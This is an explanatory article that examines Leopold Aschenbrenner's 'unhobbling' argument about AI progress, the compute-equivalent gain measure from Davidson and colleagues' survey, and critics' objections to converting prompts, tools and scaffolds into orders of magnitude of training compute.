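# The unhobbling argument about AI progress

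## What does the unhobbling argument claim?

The unhobbling argument is an account of why AI systems have improved and a forecast of how they will keep improving. It starts from the idea that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do much more than they do in ordinary use. In early 2024, a typical model had to answer immediately, with few tools and almost no background on its task. According to the argument, removing those limits makes the same model far more useful, by about as much as training it with many times more computing power would.

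Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, chapter I of *Situational Awareness*. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by AGI (artificial general intelligence). "Unhobbling" is his word for fixing the obvious problems that, by default, keep models from using abilities they already have.

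Unhobbling does not mean removing safety restrictions. Tricking a model into explaining how to build a weapon, for example, does not unhobble it. The first item on Aschenbrenner's list of past unhobblings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that, as he remarks, many people know only as a way to stop chatbots from swearing.

### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information about the world. By default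 it continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases those rewards on people's judgements of the outputs. Developers then put software called a scaffold around the finished model, which gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it take many steps in a row. A model that pursues a goal inside a scaffold is called an agent.

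Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the results. They compare training runs by compute, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. Compute has grown so fast that Aschenbrenner counts it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. The unit is convenient because one can add OOMs instead of multiplying gains. For example, ten times more chips and a hundredfold better algorithm make 1 + 2 = 3 OOMs.

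That sum already uses effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute therefore counts as much as using ten times as many chips.

### Three drivers, two of them with numbers

Aschenbrenner splits the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) into its causes and projects each cause forward to the end of 2027. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, though he grants that the comparison is highly imperfect, and asks where another step of that size would lead. The projection relies mainly on the observation that models have improved fairly predictably with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

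The first driver is compute. For about fifteen years, the training compute of the largest systems has grown by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, mainly because companies have spent more and partly because chipmakers have designed chips for the purpose. The second driver is algorithmic efficiency, which has also grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year. The best evidence for that rate comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. The research organisation Epoch AI found about the same rate for language models, with wider error bars. Newer figures are broadly consistent with both estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year (0.7 OOMs) and, citing a 2024 study, gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2–6x a year (0.3–0.8 OOMs).

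Unhobbling is the third driver, and here the numbers stop.

| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Both together (the base model) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | "major" gains, from base model to chatbot | "step-changes", from chatbot to agent |

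*Situational Awareness* forecasts that effective compute will grow by 3–6 orders of magnitude over GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000 times. This total excludes gains from unhobbling, the third driver of progress, which the essay describes without giving a number. Comparing the 100,000x figure with the training runs of 2025 and 2026 therefore tests the forecast for base models, but not the claims about unhobbling.

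The best guess of 5 OOMs is also a little higher than the underlying trends imply. Compute and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, would add 4 OOMs in four years. If algorithms contribute their best guess of 2, compute has to contribute about 3, near the top of its range, which Aschenbrenner associates with a training cluster costing $100 billion or more.

### What counts as unhobbling

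Unhobbling is a kind of algorithmic progress, so Aschenbrenner has to divide algorithmic progress into two types. The first is "within-paradigm" improvements, which produce better base models and which he can count as multipliers on compute. The second is unhobbling, which unlocks capabilities a base model already has, often using a small fraction of the compute that pretraining took.

He gives the example of having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. You would do badly even if you were good at mathematics. Until a few years earlier, people had asked language models to solve problems this way. Then researchers found that they could sharply raise a model's mathematics scores, without changing the model, by prompting it to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer.

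He lists six unhobblings that had already happened:

- RLHF turned models that predicted internet text into assistants that tried to answer the question. In OpenAI's original experiments, human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as a model over 100 times larger without it.
- Chain of thought was worth, by his estimate, more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.
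- Scaffolding divided a problem among several runs of a model, with one to plan, others to propose solutions and another to criticise them. On one set of coding problems it lifted GPT-3.5 above a plain GPT-4.
- Tools gave ChatGPT a web browser and the means to run code.
- Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, went from about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.
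- Better post-training took GPT-4 from about 50% at release to 72% a year or so later on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

The examples of unhobbling vary in how clearly they release an ability the model already had. A chain-of-thought prompt or a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if the score goes up, the model must have been capable of the work under the right conditions. Tools are a partial exception, since a calculator does arithmetic of its own. RLHF and the later post-training of GPT-4 do change the weights, so a higher score could mean that training exposed an existing ability or taught a new one. Longer context fits worst, because Aschenbrenner calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", which is how he describes the gains he distinguishes from unhobbling.

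To estimate the gains from unhobbling, he cites an Epoch AI survey, which found that such techniques typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. This measure is called the compute-equivalent gain. He also cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. On its set of agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the version that OpenAI released 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding nearly 40%. He concludes that the gains from unhobbling are "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and from algorithmic efficiency.

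The arithmetic supports about half of that claim. A gain of 5–30x is 0.7–1.5 OOMs, which is similar to the 1–2 OOMs he credits to algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4 but well short of the 3.5–4 OOMs he credits to compute, unless several techniques combine without much overlap.

### From chatbot to agent

Even so, models in mid-2024 were "still incredibly hobbled". They had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer beyond a few built-in tools, and mostly answered without working anything out first. They handled short exchanges, whereas a human colleague might work independently for a week and come back with a report. They also had almost no information about the person or company they were working for. *Situational Awareness* lists three main things needed to fix these problems.

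One example is onboarding. On this view, GPT-4 had the raw ability to do a decent share of many people's jobs, but it was like a clever recruit five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. A recruit becomes useful within a month, and a model with a very long context window might become useful by reading the company's documents, message history and code.

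Another is test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering rather than during training. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which Aschenbrenner equates with a few minutes of human thought; millions of tokens would correspond to months. He calls this unused potential an overhang. He estimates that if language models could substitute test-time compute for training compute at the rate a game-playing program had, 4 more orders of magnitude of test-time compute might be worth about 3 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In his view, models lacked a few skills needed to use the extra compute, namely planning, noticing mistakes and searching among possible solutions. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them these skills.

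The last ingredient, and the most straightforward, is computer use. A model would use a computer as an office worker does, with calls, email, shared documents and ordinary applications, instead of learning isolated tools one by one.

The argument depends most on the middle ingredient. On the day the essays came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked in the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) why anyone should expect it to be easy to achieve. Pretraining had trillions of tokens of internet text to learn from, he argued, while slow, deliberate thinking had no such supply and had taken evolution a long time to produce. Aschenbrenner replied that pretraining had already done the hard part. To predict text well, a model has to form rich internal representations of the world, and these leave it with a "raw bundle of capabilities" that further training can build on. He said robotics lacks that head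 start. He did not think the remaining work would be trivial, and he guessed it would take between six months and three years.

Together, the three would produce what he calls a drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like any new hire, messages colleagues and finishes projects that would take a person weeks. It would need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "possibly not even that much better". He also expects its economic impact to be abrupt, because companies have to rearrange their work to use weaker systems and may still be doing so when the remote worker arrives and makes the rearrangement unnecessary.

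### The argument in steps

Aschenbrenner does not lay the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Language models improve predictably with each OOM of effective compute.
2. Compute and algorithmic efficiency will stay close to their trends, and will add 3–6 OOMs to base models between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.
3. Base models have abilities that the usual ways of running them do not bring out.
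4. Fairly simple techniques bring those abilities out, and in the past the gains have been about as large as those from compute or from algorithmic efficiency.
5. Large hobbles remained in 2024, namely the lack of onboarding, of test-time compute and of computer use, and developers can remove them within a few years.
6. Therefore, by the end of 2027, the leading systems will be agents that do the work of a remote coworker, and not just better chatbots.

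Steps 1 and 2 alone would give a very knowledgeable chatbot. Everything that turns the chatbot into a coworker comes from steps 3 to 5. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Step 3 is the claim that the model already has the abilities and only needs to be used properly. Step 4 is the claim that unhobbling adds as much as scaling, and step 6 is the claim about the outcome.

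If a long course of reinforcement learning produced a model that solved problems its base model never could, however one prompted it, that would support the size claim and count against the latency claim. If better scaffolds uncovered a lot of hidden ability, but the resulting agents still lost track of a project on its second day, the size and latency claims would both survive, but there would be no coworker. The coworker could also arrive with little help from unhobbling. In Patel's interview, Aschenbrenner describes a second path to agents, in which scaling alone makes each step of a model's work so reliable that long chains of steps stop breaking down.

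He hedges some of these three claims more than others. On the size of the gains, he calls unhobbling the "hardest to quantify" of his categories and finds it difficult to put on the same scale as the other two. He also says unhobblings are "likely finite", so the gains cannot continue at this pace forever. He hedges most about the outcome, where he says the error bars "are large". He thinks developers may run out of training data before they find a way around the shortage, and that unhobbling may not go far enough, which would leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He also thinks AGI could arrive sooner than 2027 if a simple trick unlocked test-time compute.

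He argues for the latency claim much more briefly. He writes that the raw intelligence is "(mostly) there" and that a model needs only a few extra skills. He qualifies this mainly in a footnote, where he says that the internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete train of thought over a month of work. A model has therefore had little chance to learn long-horizon reasoning from it, and he thinks unlocking that ability "will require a new kind of training".

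## How can a better prompt or tool be counted as extra training compute?

Algorithmic efficiency can be measured in the same unit as training compute, because researchers can estimate how much compute a better training algorithm saves. Gains from prompts, tools and scaffolds have no such shared unit. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller advance than a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz, and a chatbot that people prefer to its predecessor may do no better on either. To claim that unhobbling adds about as much as scaling, Aschenbrenner needed a way to convert these gains into compute, and he took one from a survey published six months before his essay.

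Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They call these "post-training enhancements" and use the phrase broadly. It covers fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data, but also prompts and scaffolds, which need no training at all. They sort the techniques into five types:

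- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator;
- prompting, which changes the text that goes into the model;
- scaffolding, which structures the model's work and passes information between copies of it;
- solution choice, in which the model produces several answers and some procedure picks one;
- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning.

Most of Aschenbrenner's past unhobblings fit on this list, though longer context does not. The survey includes no new experiments. It converts other researchers' published results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

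### The definition

For a given technique and a given benchmark, Davidson and colleagues define the CEG in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p, without the technique.
2. Measure the score, p*, of a model that has the same training compute and also has the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
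4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

If a model with a new prompt does as well as a plain model with five times the training compute, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A technique that has no effect has a CEG of 1. The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, balancing its size against the amount of data so that no smaller training run could have reached the same score.

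The third step is the hard one, because the model it describes often does not exist. Researchers can get around this when they study small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an experiment with a scaled-down GPT-2 of about 165 million parameters (the model's internal weights). The researchers improved the training algorithm and worked out how much more compute the unimproved version would need to predict web text equally well. Doing the same for prompts and tools would take more compute, because they often help only once a model is large. Davidson and colleagues had to rely on the few model sizes that earlier papers reported.

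### Estimating the missing number

They usually estimate a lower bound on the CEG by looking for a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger model that lacks it. Matching that result without the technique would take at least as much training compute as the larger model used, so the CEG is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold for agents that has the model propose several possible next actions, such as pieces of code, at each point in a task. It estimates how promising each action is from test results, the model's own assessment and its reflections on earlier failures, then explores the better branches further. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt containing a few solved examples. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's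 training compute, but the survey uses common estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-3.5 had a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, so LATS has a CEG above 10 on this benchmark.

LATS also uses up to 80 times the computation of a single answer, because it tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option (5 × 8 × 2 = 80). Aschenbrenner cites a comparison of the same two models on the same benchmark and describes the scaffolding as "simple".

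When the published scores do not allow a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. They use this method for a technique called process-based verification.

In ordinary verification, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model (the verifier) rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. A verifier trained only on final answers sometimes learns to give high ratings to bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. In process-based verification, people check each step of the training solutions, and the verifier learns to predict their judgements.

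This change raised the score by about 8 percentage points over an answer-based verifier. With answer-based verification, the smaller model had scored 52%, and a larger model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 72%. The 8-point gain is two-fifths of that 20-point difference. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the change was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

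### The results

Most techniques in the survey have a CEG above 5, and many are above 20. The table lists some of them, with the compute needed for any extra training and for running the model afterwards.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: train a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
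| WebGPT: train a model to answer questions with a web browser | over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: prompt the model to reason in steps | over 9 on "many benchmarks" | none | 10 |
| Verification: rate 100 solutions and submit the best | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based verification, compared with answer-based | about 8 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.001% | 1 |
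| LATS | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples, then RLHF | over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on a few language benchmarks; no gain on many others | about 0.3% | 1 |

The one-time costs support a large part of Aschenbrenner's case. According to the survey, the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and 0.1% of that is $50,000. These figures leave out wages, which can be considerable. For the process-based verifier, people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

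The CEG ignores the compute needed to run a model. It compares a technique with training compute, which is used once, even though the technique may use extra compute on every question for as long as anyone uses the model. This hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can solve one important problem, since even 200 attempts use very little compute next to a training run. But a company that answers millions of questions a day may prefer a bigger model to the technique.

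A single entry in the table can also hide differences between tasks. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had about 20 times its training compute. On another set of question-answering benchmarks, the survey's lower bound falls to 7 times. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even with a translation tool. Its gain therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20 times the training compute, and the table lists only the top of that range.

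The figure of 13 for WebGPT is based on evidence that giving the model eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing improved its answers more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. It does not come from comparing a model that has a browser with one that has none, so it mostly measures the value of extra practice with the tool.

Of the headline estimates, the one for chain-of-thought prompting differs most from the detailed results. That estimate, equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute, comes from PaLM, a family of Google language models. On two benchmarks of arithmetic word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one, with about nine times the parameters, took about nine times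 the compute to train. On one symbolic task, the prompt helped more than scaling from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 67. On other mathematics benchmarks, the improvement was smaller.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the calculation with newer models from a different study. At 52 billion parameters, chain of thought had a CEG between 1.2 and 2 (0.1–0.3 OOMs) on seven of eight datasets. They could not calculate a meaningful CEG for the eighth, the mathematics dataset Aqua, because without chain of thought the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on it than the 52-billion one. Chain of thought did, however, raise the larger model's score on Aqua by more than 10 points.

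They give two explanations for the lower estimates. The newer set contains less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. The PaLM models also make the technique look better than it is, because the largest one had seen too little text for its size and performed worse than a well-designed model trained with the same compute would have. A developer could therefore have matched the effect of the prompt with less than nine times the compute. Aschenbrenner's estimate, more than tenfold on mathematics and reasoning problems, is close to the PaLM results on arithmetic and far above anything in the appendix.

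### Why people preferred the small InstructGPT

The largest number in the table is for the first example on Aschenbrenner's list of unhobblings. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and then applying RLHF. Human judges compared the answers of several versions. By their preferences, fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and adding RLHF was worth more than another 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiply the two to get 3,900, or about 3.6 OOMs.

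They call this measure "overly optimistic" because RLHF trains a model specifically to win the approval of human judges. InstructGPT was little or no better than GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks. The exceptions were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and two summarisation benchmarks. On those three, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which gives a CEG above 130.

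In the same comparison, giving GPT-3 a suitable prompt raised the judges' approval of its answers by more than making it 130 times larger did. Making the model larger was therefore a very poor way to get it to follow instructions, so nearly any technique aimed at that problem would have looked equivalent to a huge increase in compute. This helps explain why the number is so large. Aschenbrenner's claim comparing the small model with one over 100 times larger is accurate about what the judges preferred. It is good evidence that RLHF made models useful, but not that the small model had become as capable as the large one in general.

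### Where the conversion breaks down

The same problem reaches its extreme in Minerva, a version of PaLM that its developers fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers after taking care to preserve the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. On MATH, the benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM even without voting. That gives a lower bound of 67 for the fine-tuning alone. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores instead, they got these estimates:

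| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 |

A factor of 1,200,000 is about 6.1 OOMs, slightly more than the whole increase in effective compute that Aschenbrenner estimates for the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The survey calls some of these estimates, including this one, implausibly high and concludes that the straight line does not describe how the scores grow.

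If ten times more compute adds *b* points to the plain model's score and a technique adds *d* points, the CEG is 10^(*d*/*b*). For a technique that adds 10 points, the CEG is 10 if ten times more compute would also have added 10 points, 100 if it would have added 5, and 100,000 if it would have added only 2. Because *b* is in the exponent, a moderate improvement can produce a very large CEG on a benchmark where scaling helps only slightly.

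A high CEG can therefore mean that the technique works very well, or that extra training compute barely improves scores on that test. The MATH result is high partly for the second reason. On GSM8K, the same two techniques together had a CEG of only 6.

Davidson and colleagues list several further difficulties, most of which make the estimates too high.

A technique may help a large model more than a small one, as chain of thought often does. The survey reports each CEG at the model size used in the original experiment and does not extrapolate to other sizes. It measures how much extra compute a plain model would need to match an improved one. One could instead measure how much compute the technique would save while keeping performance constant, and the two measures give different answers if the gain changes with size.

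This difficulty affects ordinary algorithmic efficiency too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes experiments comparing a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So the two drivers Aschenbrenner does quantify are less well defined than a simple sum of OOMs implies.

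The undertrained PaLM inflates the estimate for chain of thought. In two of the survey's 13 estimates, including the one for Toolformer, the compared models come from different families, with different designs and training data, so some of the difference in performance may have nothing to do with the technique.

Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model if their smaller model wins. The survey's method also keeps the highest CEG among the pairs of models on a benchmark, unless there is a specific reason to reject it. This makes sense for lower bounds if the true CEG is the same at every model size, because the highest bound is then the tightest. If the CEG varies with size, the method favours the size at which the technique looks best.

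Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of several techniques would soon produce absurdly large numbers. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each additional technique for the same task adds less than the one before, but they found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together to check this.

The survey's AlphaCode example gives some idea of how techniques combine. AlphaCode solves programming problems by generating thousands of candidate programs and submitting ten. In a test with 1,000 candidates per problem, its developers added six techniques one after another to a billion-parameter model, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques accounted for most of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score. With all six, a 300-million-parameter model narrowly beat the plain billion-parameter model, which had used about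 six times as much training compute. The six techniques together therefore have a CEG of roughly 6, about the same as many single techniques elsewhere in the survey.

However, several of the survey's highest estimates are for combinations of techniques, including fine-tuning with voting in Minerva and fine-tuning with RLHF in InstructGPT. The survey says this could indicate that combining techniques brings large benefits, but that the individual estimates are too uncertain to rely on for that conclusion.

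### Agents have no baseline

For agents, the CEG can be undefined, which is a worse problem than a noisy estimate. A scaffold can let a model run code, store information and browse the web. A bare language model can only produce text, so it cannot do a task that requires any of these things, even after a hundred times more training. In the formula above, *b* is then zero, and no amount of compute C′ would bring the bare model up to the agent's score.

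The survey mentions an agent made up of several copies of GPT-4 with access to laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction to synthesise ibuprofen, it could look up a procedure and write the code to control the hardware. A text-only model of any size would be unable to move liquid from one container to another. Davidson and colleagues say that the compute-equivalent gain is "not meaningful" for tasks like this, and they give no figure for most of the scaffolds they discuss. They can give one for LATS only because HumanEval asks for short pieces of code, which a model can also write without a scaffold.

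They suggest comparing different agents on the same benchmark instead. This would measure the value of a good scaffold over a poor one, but not the value of turning a chatbot into an agent in the first place, which is the step the unhobbling argument most depends on.

An advocate could say the missing number supports the argument. If no amount of scaling would let a chatbot do an agent's work, then "step-change" is a fair description, and any finite number would be too low. A sceptic could reply that connecting a model to a machine changes what it can access but not its reasoning. The CEG cannot resolve this disagreement, because it only applies to tasks that both a bare model and an agent can attempt.

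The METR results in Situational Awareness have this weakness. Aschenbrenner, crediting METR, reports that GPT-4's success rate on agent tasks rose from 5% to 20% and then to nearly 40%. The results have one clear advantage over most of the survey's comparisons because all three systems start from the same base model, so none of the improvement can have come from a larger pretraining run.

Turning the series into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), though, requires knowing how much better a larger GPT-4 base model would have done on the same tasks. The three results cannot show this because they all use the same amount of pretraining. The total improvement is about 35 points. If ten times more pretraining would also have added 35 points, the CEG would be 10. If each tenfold increase would have added 10 points, the CEG would be over 3,000. If a base model cannot do most of the tasks without tools,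 no figure would be meaningful. The last step in the series also changes the post-training, the tools and the scaffold together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. It is most informative to report that the same base model became roughly eight times more likely to finish METR's tasks.

### From "5–30x" to "a roughly similar magnitude"

Aschenbrenner's "5-30x on many benchmarks" matches the range in Epoch AI's web summary of the survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The summary puts the typical CEG between 5 and 30 "for relevant benchmarks". The word "relevant" matters because the gain may not extend to other tasks. A calculator could have a CEG of 20 on arithmetic and do nothing for a model's legal advice, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. According to the survey, a technique with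 a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times more compute.

A typical technique adds 0.7–1.5 OOMs, and only on the tasks it suits. On current trends, each of the other two drivers would add 2 OOMs in four years, so one technique provides between a third and three-quarters of that.

Aschenbrenner is talking about the combined effect of all the techniques that arrived in the years before GPT-4. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is a gain of about 12x, or 1.1 OOMs. Two such techniques would be worth 2.2 OOMs if they helped with the same tasks and did not overlap. Matching the 3.5–4 OOMs of physical compute that he counts between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would take more than three. AlphaCode is a reason to doubt that gains from different techniques add up this way. In the argument's favour, many of the survey's estimates are lower bounds, and they leave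 out most of the gains from agents because nobody can express those gains in compute.

Davidson and colleagues think their estimates are informative in aggregate, though each one is unreliable. They conclude that these techniques can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. That range matches the essay's figure for algorithmic efficiency before GPT-4, but it does not justify the words "at least" in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the other two drivers.

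The survey also doesn't give a rate of improvement, which the forecast needs. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year adds up for as long as it continues, but a CEG measures a single improvement. For example, researchers could discover only once that models do better when they write out their reasoning. To forecast how much unhobbling will contribute up to 2027, one would need to know how quickly new techniques arrive and how large their gains are. The survey predicts that progress will continue, and notes that later techniques have often improved on earlier ones, as process-based verification did. But it says that some techniques, such as majority voting, may be "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose among a model's answers.

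In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, their work for the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to derive a trend from the survey. Their estimates were very rough, which they attributed to problems with the CEG itself, guesses about many of the quantities involved, and their reliance on an ill-defined "average task". They concluded that the field needed experiments, particularly on how well techniques combine.

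Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has estimated that post-training improves at a rate equivalent to tripling compute each year. Over four years that is a factor of 81, or 1.9 OOMs, which would support Aschenbrenner's comparison because it nearly matches his projection for each of the other two drivers. But Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI that Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it. He lists the rate of progress in post-training among the big open problems as of February 2026, and says that developers have not published enough about the compute they use for it to establish a reliable trend.

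## What did critics say, and what were the replies?

Few of Aschenbrenner's critics gave numbers of their own. Nathan Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, checked the forecasts against public data and noted that many critiques were "purely qualitative". A later review, *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. One can also state what evidence would count against each objection to unhobbling, because each implies something about what AI systems would or would not do after 2024.

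### Does the chart measure anything?

The central chart in *Situational Awareness* has effective compute on its left axis and levels of ability on its right, from a preschooler through a smart high-schooler to an automated AI researcher. In *AGI by 2027?*, Gary Marcus (2024), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, calls the relation between the two axes arbitrary and says the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion". A rising line is bound to reach the automated researcher once that level is on the scale.

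One can also object that it is not obvious what the orders of magnitude (OOMs) measure. Aschenbrenner applies them to physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling, and readers can easily mistake the total for a measure of intelligence. Nobody has a way to count intelligence as developers count arithmetic operations.

The reply is that everything in the sum is measured in training compute, because unhobbling is counted as a compute-equivalent gain. That gain is hard to estimate but can still be meaningful. A critic can accept this, and agree that chain of thought and scaffolds help, but still deny that they make models exponentially better or will continue to do so. On this view, OOMs are the wrong unit for these improvements.

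The defence is right about the definition, at least for tasks that a model can attempt without the technique. In the last point, the critic confuses a unit with a trend. A technique can be worth one OOM and never improve again, so expressing its value in OOMs does not imply exponential growth. But Aschenbrenner's method is to count OOMs per year and extend the line, and he has no yearly rate to extend for unhobbling. Unhobblings "are not pictured" in the chart, according to its caption, so the chart is no evidence that a chatbot will turn into a coworker, whatever it shows about base models.

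The right-hand axis is a harder problem. An article on Portside questions why an automated researcher should sit six orders of magnitude (OOMs) above GPT-4 and not five, seven or ten. Such a researcher might also need kinds of advances that did not happen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who shares Aschenbrenner's alarm about AGI, as saying that AGI by 2027 is plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out".

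Aschenbrenner partly answers this in an addendum. He agrees that nobody knows what AGI will take, but argues that the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs of effective compute instead of over years. He expects about 5 OOMs in four years, whereas Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, gave 1–1.5 in a decade. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of OOMs from 0 to 10 beyond GPT-4, then 5 OOMs would give an even chance of reaching it.

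This supports his cautious wording, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", much better than his later statement that "we are on course" for it. It also assumes that some number of OOMs is enough to reach AGI, which is false if an AI coworker needs a kind of memory or learning that base models never acquire from scale.

Later experiments could test the unit by trying one technique on models of several sizes and on many tasks. The unit would be useful for forecasting if the technique were worth roughly the same increase in compute each time, but not if its value ranged from nothing to a factor of thousands. The test of the right-hand axis is whether base models several orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 come closer to doing a researcher's job, or mainly do better in exams.

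### Would the supply of fixes last?

Six past unhobblings show that there were limits worth removing, but not that a steady supply of such limits remains. A list of this kind leaves out the techniques that failed, and researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing in the legal and security publication Lawfare, adds in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner makes the case for future unhobbling mostly in conditional phrases such as "it actually seems possible" and "it could". A forecast can hardly avoid such phrases, so the complaint has more force against the confident headlines Aschenbrenner puts above them.

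Marcus thought the slowdown had already begun. He wrote in June 2024 that GPT-4 had existed by August 2022, and that he could think of no measure on which a newer model improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on the best systems of 2020. Aschenbrenner said the year had been quiet because the next generation of models was still in preparation.

His own figures also include a possible counterexample. On the MATH benchmark, the best models scored about 5% in 2021. GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release, and by mid-2024 the best result was over 90%. So the gain after GPT-4 was at least as large in percentage points as the gain before it. But this is only one benchmark, and special techniques had been unusually effective on it.

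Aschenbrenner's remark that unhobblings are "likely finite" is part of his argument that AI is going through a scale-up that can happen only once. Companies can raise their spending on a model from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and chipmakers can redesign their chips for AI, but neither can make the same gains again a decade later. If the scale-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, AGI "might be a long way out".

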